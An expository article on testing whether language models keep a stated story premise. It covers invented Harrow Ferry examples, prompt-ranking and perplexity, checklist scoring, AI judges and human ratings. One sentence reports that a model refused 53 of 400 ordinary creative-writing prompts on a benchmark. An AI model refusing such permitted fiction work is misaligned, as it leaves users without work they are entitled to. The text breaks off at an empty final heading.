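# Fiction generation as a test of whether language models follow and keep a stated premise

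## What it means for a story to follow its premise

In tests of language models, a premise is a statement in the prompt that must be true in the story the model then writes. It can be a fact about the story's world, a character, or the central event. Researchers check whether the premise is true in the story and stays true to the end. This tests instruction following at least as much as creative writing, since the model must still follow one sentence from the top of the prompt hundreds or thousands of words later.

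Take an invented example:

> In the town of Harrow Ferry nobody can lie, and everyone there has always known it.

Before checking a story against that sentence, a reader has to split it into statements that are each plainly true or false of the story:

- At least part of the story happens in Harrow Ferry.
- Nobody there says what they believe to be false in order to deceive.
- This is an inability. A law against lying, or a proud local custom of honesty, would not do.
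- There are no exceptions.
- Everyone in town knows all this.
- They knew it before the story began.

The split also shows what the sentence leaves open. People in the town can still be mistaken, keep quiet or change the subject. Read literally, the rule applies to a travelling salesman while he is in town, though many readers would accept a story in which he lies. It is also unclear whether the residents can put on a play. A fair checker either leaves such points to the writer or settles them before reading any stories.

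The list also omits the premise's consequences. In a town where nobody can lie, trials would be very short, dinner conversation could be alarming, and people would have little reason to play poker. None of this is in the prompt, but a story in which the inability to lie changes nothing has hardly followed the premise. Premise adherence is therefore the degree to which the premise is true in the finished story and affects what happens in it.

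### Five ways to fail

The fragments that follow are invented as well. In the plainest failure, the story ignores the premise:

> Tom told his wife he had been at the mill all evening. She kissed him and put the kettle on, and he hung his coat where she wouldn't smell the beer.

This is a competent domestic scene in a town that happens to have the right name. Compare a story that only mentions its premise:

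> Harrow Ferry was famous for its cider and for being a place where nobody could lie. Ellen was thinking about the cider when the storm hit.

If the rest of the story is about the storm, every statement on the list may stay true to the last line, but an editor could delete the clause about lying without having to change anything else.

A third kind of story takes the premise seriously but demotes it, either to one character's belief or to a late discovery:

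> "Folk here can't lie," old Marrin insisted. The others laughed. They had heard it before.

> On the ninth day Ellen closed the ledger and understood. Nobody in Harrow Ferry had ever told a lie. They couldn't.

Marrin's version leaves the premise as an opinion. Ellen's version makes it true, but only after nine days in what looked like an ordinary town. If Ellen is a local, her version also breaks the last two statements on the list. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) read stories by models from late 2023 and found all three patterns: the story only mentions the premise, a character privately believes it, or it is discovered late.

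A character learning something late is different from the reader learning it late. Narratologists separate the *fabula*, the events in the order they happen, from the *discourse*, the way a text tells them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) uses this distinction to sort research on machine storytelling. The Harrow Ferry premise is about the fabula, so a writer could hide the rule from the reader until the final page and still follow the premise, as long as the townspeople behave throughout like people who know the rule.

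The remaining failures need a story that starts well. Suppose the opening scene is a trial that lasts four minutes, because the magistrate simply asks the accused whether he did it. Some pages later:

> "I never touched the money," said the clerk, with the coins still in his pocket.

If a story is set in a town where no one lies and a clerk tells a lie, the story contradicts its premise, and a checker can point to the sentence that does it. A story can also drop its premise partway without any such sentence. For example, money goes missing, and a constable spends the second half of the story dusting for fingerprints and comparing footprints, when asking each resident one question would have settled the matter. This plot makes sense only if residents might lie. Both stories show premise drift, but a dropped premise is harder to catch than a contradiction.

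### Adherence, consistency, fluency and quality

Most of these fragments have local fluency, meaning that the prose is grammatical and natural and each sentence fits the ones just before it. Story consistency means that a story agrees with what it has already established, whether or not the prompt asked for those details. Literary quality is whatever makes a story worth reading, such as its plot, invention and language.

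A story can have any one of premise adherence, grammaticality, consistency and quality while lacking the other three. Suppose the premise is that nobody in Harrow Ferry can lie, and a story begins: "Town have rule, mouth cannot make false word, all people know from baby. Monday Anna brother drown. Tuesday brother ask Anna she love miller, she say no." Ten pages of that would follow the premise, but the grammar would be poor and the plot inconsistent, since Anna's brother speaks the day after he drowns. A shopkeeper's diary in broken English, with the same opening hours every day and no mention of lying, would have consistency and little else. A fractured monologue about a horse that dies and is alive again a page later might be magnificent without following the premise.

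In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected contradictions from long model-written stories. In one, a hospital receptionist reads the name Michael Johnson in a patient's file, then checks the patient's identity card, which is in the name of Robert Wilson. Each sentence is fluent, but the names conflict. Their list of nineteen error types includes broken world rules and abandoned plot elements, so it would cover the lying clerk, who breaks a rule his own story sets up. Tom and his beery coat would pass, because their checker compares passages of a story with one another, and Tom's story never states a rule for him to break. Consistency is also still a problem in its own right. *ConWriter*, an August 2026 paper on long stories, describes strong commercial models as suffering from consistency drift.

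Researchers have mostly studied premise adherence under the name of relevance, which they define in different ways. The survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (Yang and Jin, 2024) defines relevance as whether a story reasonably reflects its input, and lists fluency, coherence and consistency separately. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) notes that some researchers also use the term for staying on topic throughout. Both senses are looser than adherence. For example, a story about a town that merely prizes honesty is relevant to the Harrow Ferry premise and stays on topic, but it doesn't make the premise true.

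Even with the looser notion, ratings for following the premise can differ from ratings for other qualities. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, had three people rate each of 1,056 stories on six criteria. Ten systems of roughly the GPT-2 generation wrote most of the stories, from 96 prompts. Among the machine-written stories, coherence and engagement correlated fairly closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.62 (at 1, two ratings would put the stories in the same order). Relevance correlated weakly with the other criteria, down to 0.16 for surprise. Raters disagreed a good deal, which lowers any correlation. But they agreed more about relevance than about coherence, so disagreement probably doesn't fully explain relevance's weaker correlations.

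In *Re3*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) asked readers separately whether longer stories, of 2,000 to 2,500 words, were interesting, coherent, faithful to their premise and plausibly human. Fluent stories did not always follow their premise. In one comparison, readers took 74% of the plain GPT-3 baseline's stories for human work but found 44% faithful to the premise.

Newer models have closed that gap for short stories, at least by a coarse measure. In *Frankentext*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had several models write stories of about 500 words from 100 Reddit prompts. In yes-or-no checks, GPT-4.1 rated every plain story by Gemini 2.5 Pro as coherent and as following its prompt without conflicting details. But a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave these stories an average of only 3.18 out of 7 for quality.

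In another condition of the same experiment, models were told to write stories by combining random human-written paragraphs, copying 90% of the text word for word. GPT-5's stories followed the prompt 92% of the time but were coherent 42% of the time, and they scored 5.88 for quality.

The fragments of human prose may have inflated the quality judge's scores. Pham and colleagues checked by scoring random fragments with no connecting text, which came out a full point lower. This is some evidence against inflation, but one point on a seven-point scale is not a wide margin over incoherent text. A single overall score would hide most of this, which is a good reason to measure separate attributes of a narrative, as Liu and colleagues do.

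### How a model writes a story

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes how this works. The model takes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. For example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The input at every step is therefore the prompt plus whatever the model has already written.

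When a story reaches "Tom told his wife he had been", the premise is a short part of the input and, like the rest of the input, can only make some continuations more likely than others. If the model writes "at the mill" when Tom was at the tavern, the lie becomes part of the input too, and later sentences will tend to fit a town where some people lie. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives them room to plan, but the plan is also made of tokens and can only make some continuations more likely.

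A model can also stop following a premise because the premise is no longer in its input. The GPT-3 baseline in *Re3* dropped the oldest text whenever the prompt passed 768 tokens, which may account for part of its 44% result. Current models can process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, so when one stops following the premise of a short story, the premise is almost certainly still in its input.

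The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce its errors. The model becomes fluent and learns a lot, but it gains no particular tendency to follow instructions. When an early GPT model was told to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the text instead, writing "The small dog crossed the road."

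Instruction tuning addresses this by continuing training on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, so that compliance becomes the likely continuation. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and makes responses like the chosen one more probable. The chosen response only has to be judged better than the other, so it can still be wrong, as is the answer about ketchup in one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples. Someone comparing two Harrow Ferry stories might likewise choose the livelier one and overlook the clerk.

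Developers can also reward a model automatically when a program can check the result, for instance that an essay contains a certain keyword or runs to more than thirty sentences. Those are requirements too, meaning single checkable demands in a prompt. A program can easily count sentences, but no comparably simple program can confirm that nobody in Harrow Ferry lied.

### Why use fiction for this

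The question of who wrote *On the Origin of Species* has one right answer, which probably appears many times in a model's training data. But two excellent stories from the Harrow Ferry premise might not share a sentence, which is why Yang and Jin think it's a mistake to judge stories only by comparing them with a reference text. With no answer key, someone has to read the story to tell whether it follows the premise.

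A premise that is false in the real world makes it easier to tell whether the model is following the prompt. With a factual question, what the model has learned usually agrees with what the user wants, so a correct answer doesn't show how much the prompt affected it. In a Harrow Ferry story the two conflict, because people in ordinary stories about ordinary towns often lie. Khatun and Brown observe that a fiction writer keeps parts of the real world and changes others. Harry Potter's world, for example, has magic in it, but also friendship and school. Similarly, a Harrow Ferry story needs nearly everything a model has learned about small towns except the lying.

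A premise of this kind also affects far more of the text than most instructions do. A model can meet a word limit by stopping in the right place, but an inability to lie affects every conversation, bargain and marriage proposal in the story. Each new scene is another chance for the model to break the premise, and a careful reader can often say where it did.

The main difficulty is that writers depart from prompts on purpose. The most obvious plot for Harrow Ferry is probably one in which a girl wakes up one morning able to lie. That plot breaks the "no exceptions" statement, but every scene in it would depend on the premise. Conventions also differ. The Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, whose posts supplied the widely used WritingPrompts dataset, reminds contributors that they need not fulfil every detail, whereas Reedsy's *Submission Guidelines* for a weekly story contest make adherence to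 the chosen prompt part of the judging. A bare premise doesn't show which convention applies. The wording of a test can settle much of this in advance. Khatun and Brown asked for a story "where the following statement is true", and the story of the lying girl would not meet that request, however good it was.

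## Testing whether a story depends on its prompt

A story can follow its premise only if the prompt affected what the model wrote. This condition is much weaker than premise adherence, but story-writing models in 2018 often failed to meet it, so researchers tested for it first.

*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) introduced the WritingPrompts dataset, which pairs three years of prompts from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts with the stories people posted in reply. After bot posts, moderators' comments and stories under 30 words were removed, 303,358 pairs remained. Prompts average about 28 words and stories about 734.

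Fan and colleagues trained sequence-to-sequence models on pairs of prompts and stories. In these models, an encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the story word by word from those numbers and the words it has already written. They found that the models learned to write stories while making little use of the prompt, even though the prompt can in principle influence every word.

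Their explanation is that a model can predict the next word much more easily from nearby words than from a prompt. One story in the dataset, written for the prompt "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest", begins "A light breeze swept the ground". A model can make a decent guess at "ground" from the words before it, without any prompt. The prompt does make a fantasy landscape more likely than an office, but that connection is loose and hard to learn. Nearby words reduce the model's errors almost everywhere in the text, so training mostly teaches the model to use them.

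### The fusion model

If the easy part of a task crowds out the hard part, one remedy is to let one model learn the easy part and then train a second model on what is left. Fan and colleagues did this with a technique called fusion:

1. Train a sequence-to-sequence model on WritingPrompts in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it, so that further training can't change it.
3. Start training a second sequence-to-sequence model on the same pairs. At each word *t*, the second model computes its hidden state *aₜ*, a list of numbers from which it would normally predict the next word. It also receives the frozen model's hidden state, *bₜ*.
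4. Join the two lists end to end and compute a gate for every entry: gₜ = σ(W[aₜ ; bₜ] + c). Training sets W and c, and the function σ squeezes each result to between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply every entry by its gate: hₜ = gₜ ∘ [aₜ ; bₜ]. A gate near 0 shuts an entry out, and a gate near 1 lets it through.
6. Pass hₜ through a few more layers to get the probabilities for the next word.

The frozen model already handles grammar and common phrases, so the second model can reduce the remaining error only by learning something the first did not, such as how a story relates to its prompt. Fan and colleagues plotted the gates for one story with the prompt "Gates of Hell", and the two models seemed to divide the task this way. The frozen model supplied mostly common words and punctuation, while the second was more active for rare words such as "horned" and "robe".

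### Ranking prompts and matching stories

To find out whether fusion helped, they needed a measure of how much a model uses its prompt. Prompt ranking accuracy works as follows:

1. Take a story from the test set and the prompt it answers.
2. Draw nine other prompts at random.
3. Put each of the ten prompts in front of the story in turn, and add up the log probabilities that the model gives to the story's words.
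4. Count a success if the total is highest under the true prompt.
5. Repeat for 1,000 stories and report the percentage of successes.

A model that ignored prompts would score about 10%. People wrote the stories in this test, so the model only assigns probabilities to finished text.

Fan and colleagues used a matching test for text the models wrote themselves. They showed judges three 150-word stories by the same model, along with the three prompts in shuffled order, and asked which prompt belonged to which story. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in six. The test used 105 stories from each model, and 15 people answered each question. Fusion improved the judges' accuracy by 7%. Averaging the predictions of two ordinary models didn't improve it, even though the pair had slightly more parameters than the fusion model, so the fusion model's size probably doesn't explain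 its gain.

One baseline in the matching test retrieved human-written stories. For each prompt, it found the most similar prompt in the training set and returned the opening of a story written for that one. Judges matched these stories to prompts about as well as they matched the fusion model's. A story can therefore do well on this test by having roughly the right subject, even if its author never saw the prompt.

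### GPT-2 overtakes the fusion model

A general-purpose model soon did much better. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, See, Pappu and colleagues (2019) trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 further on WritingPrompts. It then picked the true prompt for 80.16% of 1,000 human stories. The fusion model did so for 39.8%, although it had more than twice as many parameters and Fan and colleagues had designed it partly to strengthen the link between story and prompt.

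Fan and colleagues originally reported only 16.3% for the same fusion model. See and colleagues sent them the new ranking code, and Fan's group replied that the discrepancy might come from changes to their code between the original experiments and its public release. Nobody seems to have confirmed the cause. The higher figure is better to use because it comes from the released model, but a gap this large is a reason for caution when comparing ranking scores across papers.

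See and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 did so much better because of its transformer architecture, in which each word of the story can draw on the prompt through the same powerful attention mechanism that links it to earlier words. They also credited pretraining on 40 GB of web text. Two other papers from 2019 help separate these explanations. Mao, Majumder and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Story Generation by Targeted Common Sense Grounding*, found that the same small GPT-2 scored 49.8% before any training on WritingPrompts and 80.0% after it. Ziegler, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoder-Agnostic Adaptation for Conditional Language Generation*, trained a transformer on WritingPrompts without pretraining, and it scored 80.6%. So the architecture probably mattered more than the pretraining, at least for this test.

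See and colleagues also ran a test that supports the 2018 explanation of why models neglect prompts. They took the first 15 sentences of each story and made 14 copies, each with a different pair of neighbouring sentences swapped. The fusion model gave the original a higher probability than all 14 copies about 97% of the time. It was much better at recognising whether sentences fitted the ones around them than at identifying which prompt a story answered.

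### Why perplexity barely registers the prompt

The usual measure of a language model at the time was perplexity, which comes from the average log probability per word. For a story of N words,

perplexity = exp(−log P(story | prompt) / N).

A perplexity of 37 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely words. The prompt's own contribution is the difference between the story's log probability with the prompt and without it:

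log P(story | prompt) − log P(story).

Statisticians call this pointwise mutual information. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose the right prompt adds 30 nats to the log probability of a 734-word story. That is 0.041 nats per word, which multiplies perplexity by exp(−0.041) and so lowers it by about 4%, for example from 38.1 to 36.6. A model could achieve the same reduction by predicting commas better, without making any use of the prompt.

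But the whole story is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times more probable with the prompt than without it. Suppose an unrelated prompt doesn't change the story's probability, and the two prompts were equally likely to begin with. The odds in favour of the true prompt are then e³⁰ to 1. Both results come from the same 30 nats, which perplexity averages over every word and ranking adds up.

Ranking also removes the effect of general fluency, because the story is the same in all ten cases. If the ten prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that prompt *i* is the true one is

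P(story | promptᵢ) / [P(story | prompt₁) + … + P(story | prompt₁₀)].

Any part of the story that is equally probable under all ten prompts cancels out. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) restates the general result that picking the true item from a set of random alternatives recovers pointwise mutual information, up to a constant that depends on the set. Prompt ranking accuracy keeps only part of this information, because a lead of 0.1 nats counts as much as a lead of 30 nats.

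In the published results, better perplexity does not always come with better ranking. Ziegler and colleagues measured perplexity per token, so their figures can be compared only with each other.

| Source | Model | Perplexity | Prompt ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | Fusion model | 37.54 per word | 39.8% |
| See and colleagues | GPT-2, trained on WritingPrompts | 31.54 per word | 80.16% |
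| Mao and colleagues | GPT-2, no further training | 51.29 per word | 49.8% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Transformer, no pretraining | 30.58 per token | 80.6% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 feeding a new decoder | 21.16 per token | 76.7% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 with the prompt added to its attention | 21.21 per token | 81.8% |

GPT-2 with no further training is far worse than the fusion model at predicting Reddit stories, yet it picks the right prompt more often. The last two models have almost the same perplexity but differ by five points in ranking. Anyone choosing between them on perplexity alone would have had no reason to prefer the one that uses its prompt more. (The paper's text puts the last model slightly below the plain transformer in ranking, where its table has it slightly above. The five-point gap is too large for this to matter much.)

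Researchers working on long inputs later met the same problem. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), LLaMA2 could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, yet its perplexity was comparable to that of models with much longer inputs. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* attributes the problem to averaging over all tokens, which obscures the few that depend on distant text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that in long government reports, only 1.42% of tokens were easy to predict from the full document but much harder to predict from the preceding 4,096 tokens alone. A premise about lying might likewise decide only a few words in a story, such as whether a clerk with coins in his pocket says "never" or "yes".

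### Shared words, shared names and copying

Ranking needs the model's probabilities, but simpler measures compare the text of a story with its prompt. See and colleagues tried three on 150-word stories that the two models had written:

- Word overlap is the share of the story's words, or of its two- and three-word sequences, that also appear in the prompt.
- Embedding similarity represents each sentence as a list of numbers, so that sentences with related words get similar lists, and compares the story's sentences with the prompt's.
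- Named-entity reuse is the share of the prompt's names, such as people and places, that turn up in the story.

GPT-2 scored higher than the fusion model on all three. The scores also depended on how the program picked each word. See and colleagues had it sample from the *k* most probable words, and a small *k* kept the stories closer to their prompts.

However, staying closer to the prompt didn't always make a story better. When *k* was below 100, GPT-2 generally repeated far more of the prompt's wording than human writers did. In one prompt, the queen's life is extended every time people say "long live the queen". With *k* at 10, the fusion model's story is about a visit from somebody's father. GPT-2's story keeps returning to the queen and includes the words "this queen is the reason why she's not being allowed to die". The human story begins with Charles Windsor on his deathbed, still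 heir to the throne, while his mother seems ageless.

The human opening never uses the word "queen", but it depends on the queen's unnaturally long life. GPT-2's version repeats the word and gives only a muddled explanation of what is keeping her alive. A measure of word overlap would score GPT-2's version higher, and an embedding that averages word meanings might do little better. Comparing named entities has the same weakness, since the human writer brings in the Prince of Wales, who isn't in the prompt but plainly belongs in the story.

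Chhun and colleagues later checked 72 automatic measures, many of them comparisons with a human-written story, against their human ratings. For relevance to the prompt, the best correlation on individual stories was about 0.43, from BARTScore, which is based on a model's likelihoods. Embedding-based measures that compared the story with its prompt came close, at 0.40 and 0.41. Correlations this size may be good enough to compare systems over many stories, but they're a poor basis for deciding whether one story followed its prompt.

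### What a correct ranking leaves open

A high ranking score shows that a model can match a story to its prompt, but not that it will write a story that follows the prompt. The model may also be matching them using clues that have little to do with the premise.

Names are an obvious example. Suppose that at some point in a story a model gives the word "Harrow" a probability of one in a million without the Harrow Ferry prompt, and one in ten with it. That word alone adds 11.5 nats of evidence for the prompt. If the story about Tom and his beery coat names the town, a model would very likely rank the true prompt first, even though Tom lies in the opening sentence.

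The 2018 and 2019 papers all drew their alternative prompts at random, which makes the test even easier. If the other nine prompts are about dragons, time travel and the afterlife, almost any detail of small-town life is enough to identify the right one. A harder version would use prompts that differ only in the premise, such as one where nobody in Harrow Ferry can lie and another where nobody there can sing.

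Chhun and colleagues' ratings suggest a large gap between recognising a prompt and following it. On a scale of 1 to 5, human stories averaged 4.17 for relevance. Stories by a GPT-2 trained on WritingPrompts averaged 2.81, and the fusion model's averaged 2.09, the lowest of the ten systems. The order agrees with the ranking test. But although GPT-2 identifies the right prompt about 80% of the time, its stories scored much closer to the fusion model's than to the human ones.

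A sample story from Mao and colleagues illustrates those ratings. The model that wrote it had a ranking accuracy of 80.1%, and the prompt was "Aliens start abducting humans". In the story, aliens point a gun at a man named Steve and tell him they are there to kidnap him. The gun goes off, the frightened aliens run away, and Steve continues towards his childhood toy house. A judge could easily match this story to its prompt, even though the aliens never abduct anyone.

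### Likelihood tests since GPT-2

Researchers still use these tests, though mostly for other questions. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) applied pointwise mutual information to stories from *The New Yorker* and a set of writing workshops, using 28 open-weight models. For each sentence, Sui compared how strongly the story so far predicted the author's sentence with how strongly it predicted the model's. The models' sentences depended more on the story so far in every case. Greater dependence went with slightly lower quality, as scored by another model (correlations of about −0.1).

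This agrees with what See and colleagues found about copying, where a stronger link to the context can also mean duller text. But it doesn't show that premises make stories worse, because Sui measured dependence on all the text before a sentence. A writer could surprise readers in every line and still keep the premise that lying is impossible.

Sui left out r/WritingPrompts, partly because models may have memorised its stories. Memorisation is a problem for repeating the 2018 test today, because a model that saw a prompt and its story together during pretraining could pick the right prompt from memory.

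Gurung and Lapata (2025) used likelihood as a training signal in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to write a plan for the next chapter of a published book, and rewarded each plan according to how much it lowered the perplexity of the real chapter. A drop of 2% was enough for the full reward. Over a chapter of 2,000 tokens, that small drop amounts to about 40 nats, for the same reason as in the 30-nat example. The training seems to have worked, as people preferred the resulting chapters on almost every criterion. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses the same task and reward.

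These tests require access to a model's token probabilities. To rank prompts, a tester has to supply a finished story and get back the probability of every token in it under each of ten prompts. A commercial service that returns only text doesn't allow this. A list of the most probable tokens at each step isn't enough either, because the words that matter most may be improbable. Sui had a mild form of this problem even with open models, because the software gave accurate probabilities for only the top 20 tokens at each step and Sui had to estimate the rest.

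Models that reason before they answer are harder to test, because the probability of a story given its prompt is then a sum over every line of reasoning the model might have written first, and nobody can compute that sum exactly.

Woodrow and Piech tried to work around hidden probabilities by asking models to state them in words. On short items, such as how likely people are to answer "push" when they hear "shove", the best methods reached a rank correlation of up to 0.78 with values from human data. Models were often poor at judging how common an answer was overall, which corresponds to estimating P(story) without a prompt. This is surely harder for a whole story than for a single word.

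Another approach needs no probabilities. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), a November paper covering 51,240 stories, compares stories that different models wrote from the same prompt with stories they wrote from different but similar prompts. It scores the distance between stories on a set of narrative features and then calculates

(distance for similar prompts − distance for the same prompt) / distance for similar prompts.

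A result of zero means that sharing the exact prompt made the stories no more alike than sharing a similar one. The paper is about whether different models write alike, but its comparison is close to the harder ranking test suggested above. If stories about a town without lies were no more like each other than like stories about a town without singing, the premise would have had little effect on the features measured. A positive result would show that the exact prompt mattered, but it could come from stories that break the premise in the same way, such as many in which the same kind of clerk tells the same kind of lie. Checking for that requires reading the stories, and for current models the reader is increasingly an AI judge with a checklist.

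## Scoring adherence with checklists, AI judges and human readers

Checklist scoring means splitting a prompt into single requirements and marking a story on each of them. An AI judge usually does the marking. This is a language model told to score stories against stated criteria, and it can get through thousands of stories in the time a person needs for a few dozen. Here is a fuller version of the Harrow Ferry prompt:

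> Write a first-person story of at most 600 words in which this statement is true: in the town of Harrow Ferry nobody can lie, and everyone there has always known it. Include a brass bell, and end with a departure.

Counting the premise as three items, this prompt has seven requirements. The judge gives each one a mark *m* of 1 if the story meets it, 0.5 if the story partly meets it and 0 if the story misses it. The score is the average:

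score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₇) / 7.

The first of two invented stories is narrated by a ferrywoman. Her opening line mentions that she lives in Harrow Ferry, where nobody can lie, a fact everyone there learns in infancy. A brass bell hangs by her door. When the river rises, she spends the night moving a neighbour's cows to high ground, and at dawn she takes the boat across the river and leaves for good. She talks only to the cows, which is mostly why nobody tells a lie in the story.

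In the second story, which is 640 words long, a magistrate rings a brass bell to open the four-minute trial. The court relies entirely on asking people what they did. Then the clerk, with the coins still in his pocket, says he never touched the money. The magistrate sends him to the jail across the river and goes home to supper.

| Requirement | Flood story | Trial story |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 1 |
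| At most 600 words | 1 | 0 |
| Set in Harrow Ferry | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody there can lie | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone there has always known it | 1 | 1 |
| A brass bell | 1 | 1 |
| Ends with a departure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The flood story gets full marks, although the bell never rings and the flood would be the same in a town full of liars. The checklist covers only whether something is in the story or true of it, not whether it makes any difference to the story.

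Adding an eighth item, on whether the main events would have to change if the premise were false, is not enough to put the trial story ahead. The flood story gets 0 on this item and the trial story gets 1, but their averages are then 0.88 and 0.75. The order changes only when the tester scores the premise separately. On the three premise items plus the new one, the flood story gets 0.75 and the trial story 0.88.

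A single average also doesn't show what went wrong. A story that follows every other instruction but has everyone in town lying from start to finish loses two marks out of seven and scores 0.71. The trial story got the same score because it contained one lie, 40 extra words and a supper.

A strict reader would give the trial story 0 for "nobody there can lie", since a single lie makes the statement false, but a lenient reader might give it half marks for the four-minute trial. Either rule is workable, but the tester has to choose one before marking starts, then have people mark a sample of the stories to check whether the judge applies it.

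### A yes-or-no verdict

Pham and colleagues used a simpler design for the *Frankentext* stories. Their judge, GPT-4.1, read a premise and a story, wrote a paragraph of explanation and answered true or false. Its instructions list three kinds of unfaithfulness:

- The story ignores or misreads the premise, so that required events, characters or settings are missing or wrong.
- The story adds details that make the premise impossible.
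- The story doesn't keep to a required tone, genre, point of view or length.

This is a good list, and the lying clerk clearly belongs under the second item. But under the same instructions, a story fails only if it is "completely unrelated to the premise". The trial story is related to its premise, so a judge could fail it using the list or pass it using this rule. The flood story would probably pass either way.

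Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other four models, from GPT-5 down to the much smaller Qwen3-32B, all got perfect scores for their ordinary stories. Models may have mastered short prompts like these by 2025, or the standard for passing may have been too low to tell them apart. The judge did fail some stories, though, including 9% each of the pieces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen stitched together from human-written paragraphs.

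Pham and colleagues also compared the judge with people on adherence alone. Three readers gave verdicts on 30 of the stitched stories. The judge passed all 30 and agreed with the majority of readers on 29 (97%), so the one disagreement must be a story that most of the readers failed. Marking every story "faithful" without reading it would have produced the same agreement rate.

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement *pₒ* with the agreement *pₑ* that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them says yes:

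κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 29/30, so kappa is 0. That doesn't prove the judge is bad, because only one of the 30 stories was a failure. The check could show that the judge passes faithful stories, but it could barely test whether the judge catches unfaithful ones.

### Ten required elements

Lech Mazur, who maintains a set of language-model benchmarks, built one that is closer to a checklist. *Lech Mazur Writing*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue, describes the original version. Each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements: a character, an object, a core concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. Seven AI judges graded each story on 16 questions, and the final score was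 the mean grade on a scale from 0 to 10.

The judges rated how well the story integrated each element, which is better than asking only whether the element appears. A judge could mark the flood story down for its silent bell. But the other questions were about qualities such as plot, atmosphere and originality, and the final score combined everything. Suppose ten questions concern the elements, six concern craft, and all count equally. A story that gets 10 on every craft question and 6 on every element scores 7.5, and so does one that gets 6 on craft and 8.4 on the elements. A reader therefore can't tell from the combined score which model follows instructions better.

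Mazur has since replaced the grades with comparisons. A judge now reads two stories written for the same ten elements and decides which is better, and by how much. A statistical model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone turns these decisions into one rating per writer. In its simplest form,

P(A's story beats B's) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / s),

where r_A and r_B are the two ratings, s sets the scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50%. Comparisons can still separate strong models when every judge would give all of them a 9, which is probably part of their appeal.

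Only differences between ratings matter in this formula, so Mazur fixes the scale by setting the average rating to zero. Suppose three models have ratings of 1, 0 and −1. If a much weaker model joins at −4, the average falls to −1. Every rating then goes up by one point to bring the average back to zero, so the best model moves from 1 to 2 even though it has written nothing new.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which requires scores with a fixed meaning. The new ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, so Epoch AI froze its data at the last 0–10 leaderboard, from August 2025. It also labels the benchmark "Flawed", presumably in part because of the new ratings, but gives no separate reason.

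Comparisons have another weakness as a test of premise adherence, because one story wins even when both break the premise. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 led Mazur's ranking of 23 models with a rating of about 4.0, so judges usually preferred its stories, but the rating doesn't measure how many of the ten elements those stories used. Claude Opus 4.7, in third place, had refused 53 of 400 prompts, which Mazur left out of the ratings and disclosed in a note. Leaving out refusals is reasonable when comparing finished stories, but a model that refuses has also failed to follow the prompt.

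### Asking people how relevant a story is

Testers can also have people rate stories without a checklist. Chhun and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate stories for relevance from 1 to 5. The workers also saw a human-written story for the same prompt, so that they could calibrate their ratings. To show that they had read the text, they had to write down the name of the first character mentioned.

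One prompt describes an afterlife in which the dead must fight every insect and animal they killed, and the main character used to be an exterminator. The human story opens 3,000 years into the fight, with raccoons scratching at the narrator's eyes. Its three ratings for relevance were 5, 2 and 4. In one of the machine-written stories, hell is a young man lying unconscious on his floor. That story was rated 5, 3 and 3, which gives it the same average as the human story, 3.67.

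The raters may have judged different things. One could give the second story a 5 because it is about hell, while another could give it a low mark because its opening has no arena, animals or exterminator. With a checklist, they would at least disagree about something specific. They may also have rushed. Chhun and colleagues expected the whole task, including six ratings, to take 90 to 120 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a clerk's lie near the end of a story.

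The reliability of the three-person average for relevance was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.65), where 1 would mean that another three raters would reproduce the scores exactly. The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates how reliability grows with the number of raters, gives about 0.24 for one rater and implies that reaching 0.8 would take about 13 raters per story. Few research budgets could cover that many raters, and asking narrower questions is probably a cheaper way to raise reliability.

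With only three raters, the scores are a shaky standard for deciding whether an AI judge was right about one particular story.

### How far to trust an AI judge

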